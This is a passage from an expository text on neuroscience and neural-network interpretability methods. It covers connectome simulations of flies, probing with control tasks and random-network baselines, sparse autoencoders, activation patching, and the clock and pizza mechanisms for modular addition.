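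Wiring and task together still left some questions open. One subtype, T4c, responds to upward motion in real flies. The 50 versions fell into three groups:

| Response of T4c in the model | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The groups' errors are too close to show which group is right, but a simple recording can help. In the downward group, Mi4 and Mi9, two of the cell types that feed into T4c, have swapped their preferences for light and dark. Recording how either responds to a flash can rule that group out. Tuning curves revealed little about the chip, but they are useful here because the wiring and the task have left only a few candidates.

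Older recordings also contributed to this success. Lappalainen and colleagues knew which task to train the model on because others had spent years studying how flies see motion.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons of the fly's brain without training the model on a task. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. The model has one adjustable number, the effect of a single synapse. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons made a particular motor neuron fire in every run. That motor neuron helps to extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. When they shuffled the connection strengths, the same activation made it fire in only 1 of 100 runs.

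They then used the model to predict whether activating each of 106 cell types would make a fly extend its proboscis. They tested these predictions by activating the same cells with light in living flies.

| Prediction | Fly extended its proboscis | Fly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Will extend | 10 types | 1 type |
| Will not extend | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 95 per cent of the types, but predicting "will not extend" every time would have been right for 87 per cent. Precision and recall are more informative. Ten of the model's 11 positive predictions were correct, and it found 10 of the 14 types that cause extension.

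Some of the model's failures have likely explanations. It missed a cell type called Phantom, which triggers feeding in real flies, probably by inhibiting another inhibitory cell. The simulated neurons are silent until something excites them, so there is no inhibition for Phantom to remove. The model also missed a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides, like some of the worm's wireless connections.

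These results don't mean that wiring is more informative in flies than in worms, because Shiu and colleagues predicted a yes-or-no outcome for one behaviour, while Randi and colleagues compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons. Finer predictions are also difficult in flies. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* reports that Currier and Clandinin recorded from many cell types in the fly's visual system and found that types with some similar connections did not necessarily respond alike. Clandinin calls simulations based on the connectome a "sketch" of what an area does.

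### How many neurons to record

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many recordings are needed to determine what the wiring alone does not. They simulated a "teacher" network representing a brain and gave a "student" network the same wiring but not the properties of the individual cells. They adjusted the student until it matched the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. The student then predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, which it failed to do without the teacher's wiring.

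The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity (roughly, how many independent patterns it contains), not on the number of neurons. The ring of head-direction cells shows why. If a and c in the formula for the bump are known, a cell that prefers 0 degrees gives cos θ₀ and a cell that prefers 90 degrees gives sin θ₀. Together they give the position of the bump and therefore the activity of every other cell, whether the ring has eight cells or 8,000. In this example the formula relates the recorded cells to the others, as the wiring does for the student. One of Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's teachers was based on the fly's head-direction circuit. A real brain is harder because nobody knows the right equations for its cells.

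Fitting a model to recordings is riskier without a wiring diagram. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* describes how researchers fitted networks to recordings from the cortex, then tested them on interventions absent from the training data. Standard networks predicted the effects poorly, but adding some known biology, such as separate excitatory and inhibitory cells, improved the predictions.

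The MICrONS project has matched activity to wiring for nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in the mouse visual cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that artificial networks that start from these data do better on decision-making tasks than networks that don't. This shows that cortical wiring is a good starting point for training, but a network can do well on a task without working like a mouse's brain.

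### Why the ring survived

Four cases are too few to estimate how often conclusions from recordings are correct, but the ring and LIP differ in ways that probably matter. The strength of the correlations is not an important difference, because the activity of LIP cells closely follows decisions.

Researchers had recorded head-direction cells in conditions that separated the possible causes of their firing. In darkness, for example, the head still turns but the view no longer changes. In the standard decision task, the evidence, the decision and the plan to move the eyes develop together, so a cell that followed any one of them could show the same gradual rise in firing.

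The ring theory also specified connections, which researchers could look for in a wiring diagram. They could also use the theory to predict, before anyone had done the experiment, that an artificial bump would replace the real one and persist. The usual claim about LIP assigned the adding to an area without specifying which connections do it. Silencing the area was the obvious test, but the result was ambiguous because other areas may have taken over.

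Finally, the ring theory described how cells interact, not where they are. Mammals have head-direction cells in several regions. If researchers had silenced one region because its cells were well tuned, they might have found that the animal could still track its heading, much as the monkeys could still judge motion without LIP.

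## Reading neural networks from their activity alone

Researchers have complete access to artificial networks, as Jonas and Kording had to the chip, but many methods for interpreting these networks leave them unchanged and look only for patterns in their activity. Some measure what a single unit responds to, much as a tuning curve does. Others train a probe to read a property from many units at once. Sparse autoencoders resemble the analysis that reduced the chip's 3,510 traces to six components, except that they usually produce more components than the network has units.

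### Selective units that a network can spare

To measure a unit's tuning in an image network, a researcher shows the network labelled pictures and averages the unit's activation for each class of picture. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, summarised the result as

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

where μ₁ is the average for the class that excites the unit most and μ₂ the average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

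Morcos and colleagues then ablated units by fixing their activation at 0 and measured how much worse the network's answers became. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and this damage was only 0.095, and many of the most selective units were not needed. In a network that classifies small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the selective units tended to matter less than the others. The negative correlation came almost entirely from the early layers, and the later layers showed no correlation.

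As in other lesion studies, ablating one unit at a time can underrate units that have substitutes. Morcos and colleagues also measured selectivity only for whole classes. A unit that detects fur would help to recognise many animals but have low selectivity for each. Selective units may therefore still be useful, but the experiment does show that a sharp tuning curve is poor evidence of a unit's importance, as Jonas and Kording's brightness-tuned transistors had already suggested.

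### A probe and its control

A single unit's tuning reveals little about information spread over many units, but a probe can find such information. The researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the activations, trains a small classifier (the probe) to predict the labels from them, and tests it on examples not used in training. A linear probe classifies each example by whether a weighted sum of the activations is above or below 0.

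Suppose a language network has two units, and a researcher wants to know whether they distinguish nouns from verbs. The last column of this example contains labels chosen at random.

| Word | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Real label | Random label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | noun | A |
| dog | 2 | 0 | noun | B |
| eat | 0 | 1 | verb | B |
| run | 0 | 0 | verb | A |

The probe s = a₁ − 1 gives 1 for both nouns and −1 for both verbs, so its accuracy on the real labels is 100 per cent. No linear probe can do this for the random labels. The activations of "cat" and "run" add up to (2, 1), and so do those of "dog" and "eat", so any linear probe gives the two pairs the same total score. It therefore can't score both words of one pair above 0 and both words of the other below 0, as the random labels require. At best it gets three of the four words right, an accuracy of 75 per cent.

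A more flexible probe, with its own layer of units, could fit all four random labels. Its perfect score on nouns and verbs would mean little, because it could learn any labels for these words.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made this comparison with a real network, an early language model called ELMo. Their probes had to assign each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of a unit.

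| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units learned arbitrary tags almost as well as real ones. It would look like the best of the three if judged by real tags alone. The control also affected a comparison between ELMo's layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have its small advantage in accuracy because it makes individual words easier to identify.

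Control tasks rely on the assumption that the network's activity contains no information about the random tags, but activity that identifies a word also identifies its tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose measuring instead how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs a lot of memorising makes the message longer, even if it ends up just as accurate as one that needs less.

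Some recent probes pass their controls easily. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), small networks performed tasks such as parity, which means determining whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. Probes read the parity with at least 99.97 per cent accuracy, while control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The activity clearly contained the information, but the probes' accuracy doesn't show whether the networks used it.

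### Dead salmon and random networks

A probe can also pass its control by reading information that was already in the input. High selectivity therefore doesn't show that a network learned or computed a property, though it may indicate, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says, that the network genuinely encodes it. Researchers can test whether training produced the result by applying the same method to an untrained network.

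*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a 2009 brain-scanning experiment. Researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis, which found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. The analysis tested many small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests. If a researcher tests 10,000 volumes of pure noise and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false positive in each, about 500 will look active.

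A standard correction removes errors of this kind. A harder case is a probe that really does beat guessing but would do just as well on a network with random weights. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose repeating the whole analysis on B randomised copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

where k is the number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one. With 100 random networks, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network. If seven do, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05.

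They tried the test on probes of two small language models, BERT and Pythia-160m:

| Property | Network | Layers that beat random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | Middle layers only |
| Location of a named place | Pythia-160m | Clearest in the final layers |

Probes on every layer of BERT had done much better than chance on the film reviews. Random weights scramble a sentence but don't erase the differences between words, so a review containing "dreadful" still produces different activity from one containing "superb". A probe can learn to use that difference.

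The place-name test shows where such information comes from. Méloux and colleagues kept Pythia's learned embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, and randomised the layers above them. A probe of the embeddings alone predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45, and a probe after the random layers still reached about 0.38. Much of the apparent map was therefore in the embeddings, although the trained layers made it somewhat easier to read.

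The result for film reviews leaves open the possibility that BERT learned something about sentiment. The probes used only 1,000 sentences and averaged the activity over each one, and the trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers. The network may well also rely on information that its input already provides. To show convincingly that a network has learned to represent something, researchers need both random networks and control tasks. Random networks let them separate what training added to the layers from what was there before, and control tasks help them judge how much the probe memorised.

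### Splitting activity into features

Unlike probes, which can find only properties that a researcher has thought to label, sparse autoencoders need no labels. Researchers turned to them because many neurons (units that apply a nonlinear function) in language models seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the single neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding.

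One explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using combinations of neurons. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives an example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". With 512 neurons, there are 130,816 pairs. The scheme works only if few concepts are active at once, since a cat on a chair and a cat with bread would both activate all three neurons.

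A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts from the combinations. It is a separate small network that approximates the recorded activity, x, as a sum of directions:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each direction, d, is a fixed pattern across the neurons, called a feature. Each z is the strength of that feature for the current input, and is either positive or 0. Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for calculating the strengths, to make this quantity small:

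(squared error of the approximation) + λ (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The second term penalises activity, so most features stay at 0 most of the time. Some versions instead limit the number of active features directly.

Suppose two neurons have the activations (3, 4). The autoencoder could use one feature for each neuron, with strengths of 3 and 4. It could also use a single feature in the direction (0.6, 0.8) with a strength of 5. Both reproduce the activity exactly, but the penalty is 7λ for the pair and 5λ for the single feature. Training therefore favours the single feature, even if the network calculated the 3 and the 4 separately for different purposes.

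Finally, researchers work out what the features mean. They collect the passages of text that activate a feature most strongly and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. A language model then uses the description to predict which other passages activate the feature, and the accuracy of its predictions serves as an interpretability score. In *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, Anthropic reported splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. A human rater who did not know which were which found the features easier to interpret than the neurons.

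### Interpretable features without learning

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on the Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. In many cases, especially in the larger models, features from the random and trained networks had similar interpretability scores. As a control, they replaced each word at the input with new random numbers every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. A high score can therefore show that activity reflects something about the text, but often can't show that the network has learned anything.

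The features themselves did differ. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, whatever the layer. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to describe and predict, so it scores well. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained networks, and they cite an earlier study in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess-playing network than from a random one.

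In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model unchanged and randomised part of the autoencoder. In their strongest version, they set each feature's direction at random and kept it close to that starting point throughout training.

| Measure (higher is better) | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
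| Interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Classifying texts with a single feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the last measure, the researchers intervene on the model's features, for example so that it places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. Even on this measure, the fully trained autoencoder and the partly random one scored similarly.

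However, "partly random" overstates how random the directions were, because they could turn by up to about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. Autoencoders with completely fixed random directions reproduced only 0.58 of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts. Training the directions makes a difference, but the usual scores can miss much of the effect.

Korznikov and colleagues also generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When all the features were equally common, three of four types of autoencoder reproduced about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features. The fourth found 99.9 per cent of them. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, even that type found only 43 per cent. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right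 parts. Still, the large differences between types are a reason to improve the method rather than abandon it. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the evaluations, not of autoencoders.

### One neuron, one job?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that single neurons are much easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Cammarata thinks much of the field misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron.

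A well-known neuron in an image network responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had treated it as a standard example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

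In 2023, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL, but with newer AI tools now finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500. For a larger model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, 7 per cent have two related ones and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

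With a sample of 500, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points either way. The result depends much more on the criterion for "one main meaning". *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes an earlier study in which people who looked briefly at ordinary neurons found a plausible meaning for 35 per cent of them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the 1.7 and 90 per cent figures are not directly comparable. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, considers Cammarata's definition too loose and says several of the examples still look like mixtures. A broad label such as "pointed shapes" can cover many things that a stricter judge would count separately. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audit of Qwen3-32B preliminary.

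These percentages measure the share of neurons that a researcher can describe from what activates them, so they are correlational evidence. Showing the network carefully chosen pictures strengthens that evidence. If a neuron responds to pointed cats and pointed tables but not to round snails, the point is probably what activates it. But finding out what the rest of the network does with the neuron's output requires changing the neuron. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind. It found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as autoencoder features do, and it used neurons to locate circuits that causally affect the model's behaviour.

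If Cammarata's findings hold up, networks have more units like those in the earlier example that represent temperature and humidity separately, and fewer like those that represent the sum and difference of the two. That would make a network's parts much easier to list. In 2023, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* had already found clear examples of both single-meaning neurons and concepts in superposition, so the dispute is mainly about proportions.

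A list of parts still doesn't explain how they work together. Every transistor in the 6502 is a simple switch, but knowing this did not help Jonas and Kording's analyses find the adder. Nanda makes a related point about safety. A neuron for pointed objects could take part in a plan to seize power when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and no one could tell this from either label.

### Detectors, predictions and hypotheses

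For some purposes a correlation is enough. The boiler's red lamp, for example, reliably shows when the heating is on. Goodfire lists among its projects a system for Rakuten that uses probes on autoencoder features to detect personal data. Engineers can check such a detector against texts that people have labelled, without knowing how the network uses the information. They have to repeat the check when the network or the texts change, because the correlation may no longer hold. According to Astral Codex Ten, however, attempts to use autoencoder features for practical tasks such as lie detection have generally failed to beat simpler methods.

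Observation can also help researchers decide where to intervene. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main comparison beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, so position alone could not explain the results. A researcher who can't patch every state could use such a probe to choose which ones to try.

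Exploration needs less protection against false positives as long as a proper test follows, which is why Méloux and colleagues exempt it from their statistical requirements. OpenAI's *Introducing Activation Atlases* describes an example from an image network. A map of the network's activity suggested that it distinguished woks from frying pans partly by the presence of noodles. Researchers tested this hypothesis by adding noodles to the corner of pictures, which made the network misclassify them 45 per cent of the time.

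## Intervening inside neural networks

Adding noodles to a picture changes a network's input. Researchers can also change the activity inside a network while it runs and see how the output changes. They can restore the network afterwards and repeat any run exactly, as Jonas and Kording could with the chip.

### Removing and replacing activity

The effect of an ablation, like that of a lesion on the chip, can depend on what replaces the normal activity. Suppose a unit's activation normally lies between 9 and 11. Setting it to 0 gives the rest of the network a value that never occurred in training, and the output may go wrong for that reason alone. Mean ablation sets the unit to its average, 10, which removes only the information carried by its variation.

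Arora and colleagues use mean ablation to test a proposed circuit in two ways. They first keep the circuit, ablate everything else and calculate

faithfulness = (C − N) / (W − N)

Here W measures the behaviour in the whole network, C measures it with only the circuit intact, and N measures it with everything ablated. Suppose that after "The parents", a language model scores "are" 5 points higher than "is". If the lead is 4.8 points with only the circuit intact and 1 point with everything ablated, faithfulness is (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.95. A second test ablates the circuit and keeps everything else. The same formula should then give 0, because a higher value means that other parts can also produce the behaviour.

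Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another run, so the new value is one that the network really produces. A typical experiment has four steps:

1. Choose two inputs that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs. Call them the source and the base.
2. Run the network on both and save the activations from the source run.
3. Run the base input again, but replace one activation with its value from the source run. Let the network calculate everything after that point as usual.
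4. Calculate how far the output has moved from the base output towards the source output.

Suppose a small network has inputs x and y and three units, h₁ = x + y, h₂ = x − y and h₃ = 2x. Its output is 2h₁ + h₂.

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output | Effect of patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source (x = 3, y = 1) | 4 | 2 | 6 | 10 | |
| Base (x = 1, y = 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | |
| Base with h₁ from source | 4 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 67% |
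| Base with h₂ from source | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 33% |
| Base with h₃ from source | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0% |

A probe could read x perfectly from h₃, but patching shows that the output doesn't depend on this unit. The effects add up to 100 per cent because this network calculates only weighted sums, but they often don't in real networks, which have nonlinear steps.

### Swaps in a network and in an algorithm

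Patching shows that an activation matters, but not what it stands for. A stricter test is to propose an algorithm and check whether swapping activations in the network has the same effects as swapping the corresponding variables in the algorithm. If it does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it first calculates S = a + b and then adds c. The base input is 1, 2, 3 and the source input is 5, 1, 8. In the algorithm, replacing the base's S with the source's S, which is 6, gives 6 + 3 = 9. The researcher then copies the activations that supposedly hold S from the source run into the base run. The hypothesis passes for this pair of inputs if the network answers 9. If the activations held b + c instead, which is 1 + 8 = 9 in the source run, the network would answer 1 + 9 = 10.

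The two algorithms give the same sum for every ordinary input, so their outputs alone can't distinguish them. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

### Modular addition, where the waves are the mechanism

The best-known complete explanation of a trained network is of one that does modular addition, in which counting starts again at 0 on reaching a fixed number. Hours on a clock work this way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. The network scores each of the 113 possible answers, and the one with the highest score is its output.

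The first clue was a spectrum. As an input number ran from 0 to 112, activity throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves. These waves run across the possible inputs, not over time as brain rhythms do. Frequency k means k full cycles over the 113 numbers, so each step of 1 turns the wave by an angle of

w = 2πk / 113

The embeddings of a and b had substantial strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. So even in this network, the spectrum of the embeddings contained a peak that contributed little to the answer.

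The waves suggested that the network treats numbers as angles and adds the angles, using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and a similar one for the sine. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90 degrees. For 10 + 3, the identity gives a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87. The sine comes to 0.5. These are the cosine and sine of 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock.

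Each frequency then contributes cos(w(a + b − c)) to the score of a possible answer c. This is largest when c is the correct sum, but with a single frequency, some wrong answers score almost as high. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct one, because 8 × 14 = 112 and the wave has almost completed a full turn. With k = 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The two frequencies together give the correct answer a score of 2 and this wrong one about 0.01.

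Nanda and colleagues checked the hypothesis against the weights. Cosine and sine waves at the five frequencies described the weights from the neurons to the answer scores almost perfectly, with an error below 0.55 per cent. They then examined the activity that these weights read. For the cosine at frequency 14, its two largest terms were

44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb)

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and they nearly are. The expression, simplified to 44.1 cos(w(a + b)), accounted for 93.2 per cent of the variation in that activity.

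Ablation then tested whether the network depends on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the answer scores clearly increased the loss, a measure of error that is 0 for perfect predictions. Removing any other frequency did no harm. Larger changes gave even clearer results:

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the answer scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
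| Keep only the ten cosine and sine directions in the neurons' activity | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of ln 113, or about 4.73, and the last ablation left this network with a higher loss than that. The first two ablations improved its performance, presumably by removing activity that only added noise.

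Nanda and colleagues also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with fitted formulas made of sines and cosines. The loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change. This comes close to Jonas and Kording's standard of understanding a region well enough to build a synthetic replacement.

The network was trained on 30 per cent of the possible pairs and soon memorised them. It failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose suddenly. The explanation let Nanda and colleagues track a gradual change that accuracy alone had hidden. They measured how much the network relied on the five frequencies at each stage and found that the circuit had formed between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before the jump in accuracy.

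The 6502's clock signal is the same whichever numbers the chip adds, whereas the network's waves encode the numbers, and the network adds them by combining the waves. A frequency peak can therefore reflect the computation itself, but Nanda and colleagues needed the weights and the ablations to show that this one did.

### The clock and the pizza

The same kind of spectrum can come from a different procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two types of transformer to add modulo 59. One had standard attention, which moves information between positions in the input and adjusts how much it takes from each. The other had constant attention, in which those amounts are fixed. The embeddings of both usually formed circles, with the numbers spaced around them like hours on a clock.

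Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with standard attention adds angles, as Nanda and colleagues had described, and called this procedure the clock. The network with constant attention instead averages the two points on the circle. They named this procedure the pizza because it works inside the circle, where each answer has its own pair of opposite slices. For the horizontal coordinate, the average is

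½(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2)

On a 12-hour clock face, the point halfway between 10 and 3 lies close to the centre, at an angle of 15 degrees clockwise from 12. Doubling this angle gives 30 degrees, which is 1 o'clock.

Neurons can double an angle without multiplying their two inputs together. For example, a neuron that squares a cosine produces a wave at twice the angle:

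cos²(θ + φ) = ½ + ½ cos(2θ + 2φ)

The phase φ, or starting angle, doubles as well. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports this pattern in the weights of a trained network, where each neuron's output phase was twice its input phase. Its neurons used ReLU instead of squaring. ReLU turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, and applying it to a wave also produces a component at twice the angle.

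The pizza has a weakness that the clock lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on a clock face, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. More generally, the strength of the pizza's answer depends on the distance between a and b:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to identify the procedures. They also measured whether small changes to the two inputs had the same effect on a score. The effects should be the same in the pizza procedure, because only the average of the inputs matters. In the clock procedure, the effect of changing one input depends on the other.

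| Test | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Distance irrelevance (0 means that the correct answer's score depends only on a − b) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles of the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

In the last test, Zhong and colleagues intervened on the constant-attention network, leaving it with only one circle. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at certain distances between a and b. The standard network's accuracy did not depend on this distance. Several circles make the pizza algorithm reliable because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

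With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75 per cent might have looked like a good fit. In both studies, researchers formed a hypothesis from the periodic structure, then used the weights and interventions to determine which procedure could be right.

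### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed how different the procedures are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* treats clocks and pizzas as two versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese remainder theorem. According to this theorem, for example, any whole number from 0 to 90 can be identified by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If dividing by 7 leaves a remainder of 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If dividing by 13 leaves a remainder of 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number from 0 to 90 on both lists is 10.

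On this account, each frequency likewise narrows the possible answers to a group, and the correct answer is where the groups overlap. The groups are approximate because the waves need not divide the modulus evenly. McCracken and colleagues calculated that the number of frequencies needed for a clear answer grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained followed this pattern. When they replaced neurons with simple waves, accuracy remained intact over a wide range of training conditions.

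Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the clock doesn't arise naturally in training. They downloaded one clock and one pizza network trained by Zhong and colleagues and examined the inputs to neurons with the same frequency. In both networks, two components explained more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the plotted inputs formed the disc that averaging would produce. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. On one statistical measure, the two types of transformer were about 0.02 apart, while a simpler network that added the embeddings directly was about 0.1 from each.

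This is good evidence that the supposed clock network starts with something much like the pizza's average. But the shape of the activity is again only correlational evidence, and two networks could start from the same disc and use it differently in later steps. Whether the two networks compute the same way also depends on the level of description. Combining several waves so that only one answer scores highly is a single algorithm in Marr's sense, while multiplying and averaging are different ways to carry it out. Predicting which sums will fail after an ablation requires the finer description.

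Training can also change how many frequencies a network relies on. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports an experiment with addition modulo 31, in which researchers kept only a network's strongest frequencies. After standard training, the network needed an average of 6.7 of the 15 possible frequencies to recover 95 per cent of its accuracy. With a different learning rule, it needed 9.3.

### Backup parts and dormant pathways

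Modular addition allows unusually clear tests because a researcher can check every possible input. Interventions are harder to interpret in language models, partly because one component can make up for the loss of another. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues reported that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, a later layer often changed its activity and restored part of the lost effect.

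Suppose a part contributes 4 points to a score of 10. When a researcher ablates it, a later layer adds 3 points more than before, so the score falls only to 9 and the part seems to contribute 1. If the researcher holds the later layers at their original activations, the score falls to 6, which shows the part's direct contribution of 4. The smaller measurement is still useful because it predicts what would happen if the part really failed. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that this kind of compensation, called self-repair, occurs in many language models, but is usually incomplete and varies greatly from one text to another.

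Patching can have the opposite problem and make a part look important when the network doesn't normally use it. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda raised this objection to patching along a single direction in a network's activity. Suppose one component of the activity, u, tracks a fact about the input but has no effect on the output. A second component, v, affects the output but is always 0 in normal runs. The base run has (u, v) = (−1, 0) and the source run has (1, 0).

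A researcher who patches the direction halfway between u and v changes both by the same amount, so the base activity becomes (0, 1). This makes v active, which switches on a dormant pathway and changes the output. The researcher may then wrongly conclude that the network reads the fact from this direction. Patching both u and v in full would have given (1, 0) and left the output unchanged.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition was too broad, because it would also classify some intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the directions. The algebra shows that the problem can arise, so the dispute is about how often it does. A sensible check is to patch the whole component too. If only the chosen direction has an effect, the result is suspect.

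### Where a fact passes and where an edit works

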